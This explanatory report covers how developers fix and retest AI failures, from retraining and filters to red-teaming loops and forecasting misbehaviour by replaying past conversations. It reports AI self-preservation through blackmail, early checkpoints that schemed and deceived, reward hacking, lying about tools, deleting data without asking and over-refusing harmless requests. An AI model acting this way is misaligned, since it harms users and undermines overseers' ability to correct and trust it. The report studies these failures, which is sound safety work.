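The most common remedy is probably to train the model on new examples that show it a better answer. These are quick to produce, since another model can write thousands of them, and they work well when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a problem such as weakness to a particular jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They advise against it when the failure is a symptom of a broader problem, because the training may remove the symptom without fixing the problem.

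If the reward is at fault, better examples may not help for long. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely, so a reward that favours flattery will keep producing flattery. Rewards based on users' own ratings are especially prone to this. The scorer can also misjudge what counts as good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues once used the preference model from Anthropic's normal training, which predicts which answers people will prefer, to select good examples for the blackmail problem. This worked less well than simply checking that the AI in each example had behaved well. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should act in such a situation.

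Sometimes the developer has to correct the training data by removing examples that teach the wrong thing or restoring ones that should have been included. This addresses the cause of the failure more directly than adding new examples to the existing data, but it may require repeating a long stretch of training.

A filter blocks harmful requests or answers without changing the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a redesign. The new system needed one-fortieth of the computation of the baseline it replaced. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack produced answers to all eight forbidden test questions with detail comparable to an unprotected model's. A developer can respond to a new attack by retraining only the filter. However, the filter does not change the model's own tendencies, so a filter against dangerous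 chemistry would not stop the model from attempting blackmail.

The quickest remedy is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. In an afternoon, the medical developer could add a line telling the chatbot to ask about other medicines before it recommends anything, and could remove the line just as quickly. But the line would protect only people who use that product, and the model might stop following it in long conversations, where the developer's real users had problems.

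### Retesting, and the cost of refusing too much

After the change, the developer repeats the test that the model failed and then tries variants with different wording, longer conversations or access to tools. The developer also has to test behavior unrelated to the original fault, because even a narrow repair could presumably affect it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

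The best-known side effect is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Skye and Eam (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They took a version of Google's small Gemma 4 model that someone had stripped of most of its tendency to refuse, and asked an OpenAI model to restore its safety while keeping it useful. For 12 hours, the OpenAI model repeatedly wrote training examples, trained a fresh copy, tested the copy on 338 development questions and used the results to improve its next attempt. Skye and Eam set aside another 337 questions for the final test. A third model graded every answer three times.

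| Judgements on the held-out questions | Google's official model | Stripped model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with a harmful request | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Refused a harmless request | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |
| Combined score, out of 100 | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The repaired model almost never helped with harmful requests, but it refused harmless ones three times as often as Google's official version. Skye and Eam had foreseen this risk and ruled out any version that raised refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points. The chosen version stayed within this limit on the development questions but exceeded it on the held-out ones. The combined score alone would have hidden the problem, because the repaired model scored well above Google's. The experiment was small and used questions from two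 public collections, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

The training examples had taught more than refusal. In one, the model declines to tell a customer that a repair is finished when nobody has started it, and offers to write an honest update instead. Good examples like this evidently do not guarantee that a model will judge correctly when to refuse questions it has not seen.

Filters can also refuse harmless requests. The redesigned Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. Most people never ask Claude about anything close to biological or chemical weapons, so the refusals may fall mainly on the few who work in neighbouring fields. A toxicologist could then be refused far more often than once in 2,000 requests. A developer needs to measure the refusal rate for such people separately, just as the medical developer needed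 its 500 harmless health questions.

### Early experiments in repeated attack and repair

Researchers tried this loop on simpler systems before chatbots became popular. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied it to a filter for offensive messages, borrowing the idea from a method for writing secure software. They trained the filter on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the filter would pass as safe but that would be unacceptable in "a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They retrained the filter on the messages that got through and invited the workers to attack the new version.

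The experiment collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds. Workers could earn up to five points a round, with two tries at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. As the filter improved, workers used fewer swear words and relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. When they wrote offensive messages with no filter to beat, 18 per cent contained swear words, compared with only about 1 per cent by the third round.

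Dinan and colleagues also checked that the attacks, rather than the extra data, had caused the improvement. They trained another filter on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a filter. They scored both filters on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how much offensive material a filter catches with how often its flags are correct. On held-out attack messages from all three rounds, the ordinary filter scored 42 and the filter trained on attacks scored 68.

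The improvement had limits. When the workers saw part of a conversation and had to write an offensive reply to it, their average score rose again to 2.89. A remark like "reading the menu doesn't count" is harmless by itself but rude to someone who has just said that they love to read. The filter had become better at catching single offensive messages, but the workers regained much of their earlier success when the format changed. The filter also became more prone to flagging harmless comments. On the original Wikipedia comments, the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85 to 71 per cent.

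Anthropic applied the loop to a general chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to the model and chose the more helpful of two answers. In separate conversations, they tried to elicit harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. About once a week, they gave the workers their newest models, collected new comparisons and retrained.

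Bai and colleagues tested whether the newer comparisons were better or just more numerous by training two chatbots on the same amount of data, one with comparisons from the later rounds and one without. People preferred the chatbot with the newer data. This makes sense, because comparisons between bad answers give little information about how to choose between two good ones. The team also encountered over-refusal, because declining to answer was an easy way to score well on harmlessness. Models trained too hard on harmlessness tended to recommend professional help for only mildly sensitive questions.

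*Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) describes red-teaming exercises at Meta with more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud. Meta measured progress by the number of prompts per person per hour that produced a violating answer. For the smallest chat model, with 7 billion parameters, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. On average, each new version also resisted 90 per cent of the prompts that had worked on earlier ones.

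Tester-hours are a useful unit because they indicate how much effort an attack takes. But the total number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try. At 0.45 successful prompts per tester-hour, a thousand people trying for an hour would still find about 450, and they could share them. The extra resistance also had a drawback. Touvron and colleagues found that the more safety examples they mixed into training, the more often the model refused harmless questions, particularly those containing alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", which is a sweet.

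These experiments all needed people to write the attacks. *MART* (2023) describes a system that used a second language model instead. In each round, this model wrote new prompts to attack the latest version of the target model, which then trained on safer answers to them. After four rounds, the rate of violations had fallen by 84.7 per cent according to a reward model, which scores answers automatically, and by 53.7 per cent according to human judges.

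The gap matters because running rounds quickly depends on automatic marking. Repeated training may have fitted the model to answers the scorer rated highly, including those it rated wrongly. Even so, by the human judges' count the method removed more than half the violations, without a loss of helpfulness. The experiment covered only single requests and answers. *MART* leaves to future work the longer conversations in which Dinan and colleagues had seen the attackers recover.

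Microsoft used a similar loop on Phi-3, a released family of small models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "break-fix" cycle. The team prepared safety data, trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and ran benchmarks. A separate red team then attacked the model, and the weaknesses it found determined the data for the next round. Haider and colleagues report that the cycle significantly reduced harmful output in a range of scenarios. They also advise companies that build on Phi-3 to consider adding their own protections, since the models still have the basic limitations of any language model.

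Across five years and several kinds of system, repeated attack and repair made models harder to break with the methods the attackers were using. There is much less evidence on whether the repairs held when the situation changed.

### Audits during the training of Claude Opus 4

By 2025, developers were also testing whether models misbehaved without being asked to. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic audited for misaligned behaviour during training. The company published the results in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025).

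Many early checkpoints of Opus 4 followed harmful system prompts too readily. A checkpoint might help plan a terrorist attack if the system prompt called for it. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, tested one of these early versions and advised against releasing it, even for internal use, because it found that the model schemed and deceived so readily in some scenarios.

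Anthropic found that part of the cause was that it had accidentally left out training data meant to deal with harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made further changes over several rounds of training. When it retested the model, it judged the obedience problem largely solved. It also expected the final model to be about as likely to deceive as models already in use, though possibly better at deceiving when it tried.

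Because the audit covered checkpoints, Anthropic learned of the missing data while the model was still in training. The retest was the weaker part of the process because it relied on Anthropic's own assessment of deception in the final model, whereas the most alarming finding had come from outside the company.

Anthropic also released the model with some failures still present. In one of the blackmail scenarios, which Anthropic had built to leave few other options, the model threatened the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the scenario indicated that its replacement would share its values. Kutasov and colleagues say that after Claude 4 the company clearly needed better safety training, but did not at first know what was causing the failures or which fixes would work beyond the scenarios where it had happened to find them.

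### Training on the test and training on reasons

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the test, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its misbehaviour rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

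The examples had shown good conduct with little explanation. For the next attempt, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, then removed those instructions before training. The AI in the new examples still behaved well, but also explained its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with three times as much data.

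A third kind of training data worked as well as the largest of these sets but looked very different. In it, a user asks Claude for advice about an ethical dilemma in which they might reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Claude gives a careful answer in line with its constitution. Claude has no tools in these conversations, and nobody is threatening to shut it down.

| Data added to the training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour rate on the three tests |
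|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are equal on the test itself, apart from the cost, but they differ on a separate automated audit that covers a much wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on giving advice did best overall on that audit. Kutasov and colleagues found that direct training on test-like cases lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on the held-out audit. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while doing little to remove it. The developer can then no longer rely on the test to reveal misalignment, a problem that recurs whenever a team uses one test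 many times.

Anthropic's released models show the same difference as the experiments. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. The models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

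The quality of the written answers accounted for most of the gain from the advice data. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19 per cent. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions made almost no difference. This suggests that a developer with limited time should spend it on the answers.

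The team then trained models on material even less like the test. It used documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of them about blackmail in particular. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and in tests on a small model the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure why the stories work. They meant some of them to show good mental health, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

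Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) support part of this explanation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications. What a model learns from a set of examples therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

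This work leaves open whether teaching reasons solves the problem. Most of its experiments used smaller models, and its results cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do serious harm on its own initiative. Trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, a gap that persisted even in Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was more pessimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier account, since Kutasov and colleagues had to search through many datasets to find a few whose effects generalized. But Lindsey's team was writing seven months later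 with access to newer models, which suggests that the better methods had not eliminated narrow repairs. A developer should probably assume that a repair is narrow until a test unlike the training data shows otherwise.

### Government testers and repeated repair of safeguards

Safeguards against misuse are somewhat different, because attackers will look for whatever the last repair missed. During 2025, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), took the attackers' role in testing safeguards for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

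US CAISI and UK AISI tested several successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic patched some individually and used others to improve what its filters could detect. One attack worked for a wide range of forbidden requests, and the company decided that a patch would not be enough, so it restructured the whole system of safeguards to address the underlying type of weakness.

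Choosing between a patch and a redesign resembles choosing between training a model on a test and training it on reasons. A patch is quicker but may stop only the attack that prompted it, while a redesign has a better chance of stopping attacks that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic's account gives no times for either, so it is hard to know how long any of the weaknesses went unfixed.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a more specific example. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with other methods, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI used the reports to strengthen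 those safeguards.

The testers had far more help than a criminal would. Anthropic gave them early versions of its filters, models with some or all of the protections removed, internal documents about known weaknesses, and the filters' live scores. The two sides spoke daily during critical periods. Anthropic found that testers who worked with a system over time discovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would. Extensive access and sustained testing make the exercise very good at finding weaknesses to repair, but the access also makes it less informative about how hard the safeguards are to beat from outside.

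### Automated attack and automated repair

For wider coverage, Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay members of the public for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would match the combined findings of their hundreds of participants. It met the goal in October, nearly three months early.

Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with human submissions to the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The system worked on the same eight questions and three generations of filter, which made 24 pairings of question and filter. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

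This is a strong result on the task Anthropic chose. Anthropic compared the system with the best human entry each time and used three generations of filter, so the system did not depend on a quirk in one of them. But Anthropic both designed and judged the contest, and eight questions about biology are weak evidence about other kinds of misuse. An outsider with a comparable system could search just as quickly. The defender's advantage depends on how soon a finding leads to a better filter, and the October figures cover only the search.

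Some researchers are now trying to automate the repair as well. Anthropic has built a system called Anvil, in which Claude looks for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards, and which inspired Skye and Eam's experiment with Gemma. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, each working on one of ten known failures, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the benchmarks and tried again.

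The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. In the work on blackmail, by contrast, training directly on test-like cases had not improved results on a held-out audit. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours on the same benchmarks, and the humans' methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

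Eight hours is a short time for research, and people who work on one failure for months might do better. But much of the delay between rounds comes from proposing a fix, training a model and checking that nothing else has broken, and this experiment suggests that software can now do much of this work. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, so that they could measure whether a fix had worked instead of relying on someone's opinion. They point out that automation is more dangerous where people have to judge the results, because they may misjudge them and miss an automated researcher's errors.

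## Forecasting behaviour before release and checking the forecast

A model that passes its retests may still misbehave in use, and most safety tests are a poor guide to how often. OpenAI's standard tests for harmful content use real prompts that made earlier models fail. GPT-5 failed on about 5 per cent of these prompts for sexual content and about the same share for self-harm. In ordinary use, however, it produced disallowed sexual content about twelve times as often as unsafe answers about self-harm, in 69 of every 100,000 replies compared with about 6.

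These figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. Their method, deployment simulation, replays conversations that people had with an older model and has the candidate model write the next reply.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and discards the rest.
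2. The candidate model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the graders, which here are written instructions for another model that marks the replies. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
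5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Freezing the graders matters because a change in marking between the last two steps could look like a change in the model.

Williams and colleagues call the candidate model X and the old model Y. They estimate r_c(X), the real rate of a category of misbehaviour c once X is in use, with r_c(X→Y), the rate when X replies to prefixes taken from conversations with Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4, for example, was r_c(5.4→5.2), because the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5.2.

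Prefixes from real conversations cover situations that a test writer might not think of. The hypothetical medical developer tested only short conversations and missed a failure that occurred in long ones. If the developer had already had an older chatbot in use, replaying its conversations would probably have exposed the failure before release.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified almost all the traditional tests.

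### Measuring the error

Williams and colleagues mostly measure error as a ratio, max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁), where r₁ is the forecast and r₂ is the real rate. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. A ratio suits rare harms better than a difference, because a difference of 5 in 100,000 is small for a common fault but large for one that normally occurs once in 100,000 replies.

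The ratio is not usable if one of the rates is zero, so the researchers estimate each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases found in N replies. Suppose the graders find no cases in 100,000 simulated replies and 3 in 200,000 real ones. The forecast is then 0.5/100,001, or about 0.5 per 100,000, and the real rate is 3.5/200,001, or about 1.75 per 100,000. The error is 1.75/0.5 = 3.5. A single case in the simulation would have raised the forecast to about 1.5 per 100,000 and reduced the error to about 1.2, so errors for very rare behaviours depend partly on chance.

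### How the forecasts turned out

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details automatically and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

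The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before its release, and revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they made the final predictions without knowing the results, although the model was already in use.

When a real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases across all categories. The hard prompts cover only nine kinds of harmful content. For those, the simulation's predictions were correct in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for predictions based on the hard prompts.

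Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not predict the direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7, a much smaller lead for the simulation. For changes below a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

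The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but simply repeating the old model's rates would probably also give a high correlation, because some of these behaviours are consistently a hundred times more common than others.

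Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored both methods on how probable they made the counts observed later. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three.

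| GPT-5.4, rates per 100,000 replies | Old model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
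| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The average depended heavily on a few common behaviours. Without fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, the simulation would have had the better average. An earlier copying error had put the registered figure for this category in GPT-5.2 at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected the error.

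Williams and colleagues also found a mistake in the rates they had derived from the hard prompts, and fixing it made those forecasts more accurate. The simulation still beat the corrected forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation predicted rates more accurately than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation because the categories were chosen for having changed, and a developer cannot know beforehand which those will be. The better argument for the simulation is that assuming no change can never warn a developer of a change. For example, lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

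### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and probably no one would have thought to write a test for it.

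Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit step. When Williams and colleagues ran the automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before the real release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and it was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so this one retrospective success is weak evidence of how many subtler faults an audit would miss.

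The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, which suggested that the problem had almost gone away. The actual rate was 35.2, about three times that of GPT-5.2. A developer who relied on this forecast might have stopped working on a fault that was getting worse.

To find out why forecasts fail, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own real conversations. This gives a third rate, r_c(5.4→5.4), which separates two sources of error:

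r_c(5.4→5.2) / r_c(5.4) = [r_c(5.4→5.2) / r_c(5.4→5.4)] × [r_c(5.4→5.4) / r_c(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same simulation on two sets of prefixes, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares the same model's simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how well the simulated environment matches the product. The two errors can partly cancel. If old prefixes made a rate 1.5 times too high and the environment made it 3 times too low, the forecast would be too low by only a factor of 2.

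For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask next.

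A developer can measure the simulated environment's error before release by having the old model reply again in its own past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5 and reports median errors of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, showed no calculator hacking, but given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that result needs checking against real use.

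### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Their contents have usually changed since the original task, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about chance, once the simulator had the original record of the task, the code as it was then, a database of past tool calls and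 read-only access to network services.

OpenAI has since used the method on new models before wide internal use. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it saw increases of similar size. This is a useful check, but the forecast was not based only on the old model's traffic, because some of the prefixes came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

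OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for login credentials.

The simulation was also less convincing this time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

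### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats.

Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 of these conversations and found that 95 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the conversations were at least 18 months older than the model. In the main study, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9 per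 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The method's errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so these behaviours have few chances to appear in it. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's reasoning, which the graders use to judge dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance.

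Public data lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used an OpenAI model to judge the answers. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising because Petri is designed to look for serious misalignment in invented scenarios. It may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll leave both possibilities open.

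### What a single reply to an old conversation leaves out

In a replayed conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the candidate writes only one. Real users respond to the model they have. If a new model is warmer, people may confide in it more, and by the twentieth message the conversation may be one the old model would never have had. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. This is somewhat reassuring about common faults, but less so about harms that build up slowly. The forecast for emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate, though the simulated environment could also have caused this error.

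Past traffic also cannot show how people will use a feature that does not exist yet. Even without new features, usage changes from week to week. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of a longer period.

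OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Random past traffic is not a good substitute for red-teaming, because a determined attacker will look for situations that ordinary users seldom create.

### Nubank's invented customers

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests the agents that help customers with their bank cards. Nubank simulates whole conversations instead of single replies. A language model plays a customer with a particular problem and manner, and responds to the agent. The simulation returns invented results instead of running the agent's tool calls, so a simulated customer can report a lost card without the bank posting a new one.

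The bank wants to know which version of an agent is better, and does not need exact failure rates. It runs the current agent and a proposed replacement through the same simulation, scores both with the same graders and applies a criterion set in advance. If the replacement passes, it becomes eligible for a live trial, in which some real customers get the new version and others the old.

To check the simulator, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions that the bank had already used. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, whose simulated scores were almost identical. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence because it is based on only four versions. A simpler simulator, which gave a language model the same background information but much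 less structure, ranked the best version last.

The simulated customers were not very lifelike. Experts who read unlabelled transcripts correctly identified 42 of the 50 real ones and 35 of the 50 simulated ones. Simulated customers typically wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, so an agent that handles long explanations well could do better in the simulation than with real customers who write only a few words.

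Still, the simulation helped the bank narrow its choices. The bank ran 29 configurations of openly available models through more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose a model called Qwen3.5. In these tests, Qwen3.5 failed to look up information it needed in 35.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 2.4 per cent for the existing model, so engineers revised Qwen3.5's instructions before the live trial. In the trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

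An earlier trial compared a new card agent, developed using the simulator, with its predecessor. The bank's customer satisfaction score, which runs from −100 to 100, rose by 36.69 points. The new agent could also handle a wider range of requests, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from simulation. These trials also do not show whether the versions that failed the screen would have done badly with customers.

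Nubank's invented customers can react to the new agent, unlike the people in OpenAI's old conversations, but the simulation lacks much of the realism that lets OpenAI estimate rates. The approach makes sense for a company that can run a live trial afterwards and whose worst likely mistake is a mishandled card. It would be a poor basis for predicting how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice. It also leaves the bank's own systems untested, since simulated tools replace them.

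### Publishing forecasts and scoring them

A forecast published before release lets outsiders see whether a developer understands its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included estimated rates of harmful content and misaligned behaviour. OpenAI described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. Because the figures covered the model alone, OpenAI expected lower rates in the product, where other safeguards would block some harmful replies.

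Nobody has been able to score those estimates fairly, because by the time of the GPT-5.6 card in July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not compare the estimates with GPT-5.5's real rates. In April, the company estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy in 56 of every 100,000 replies. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet reported no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the change in measurement.

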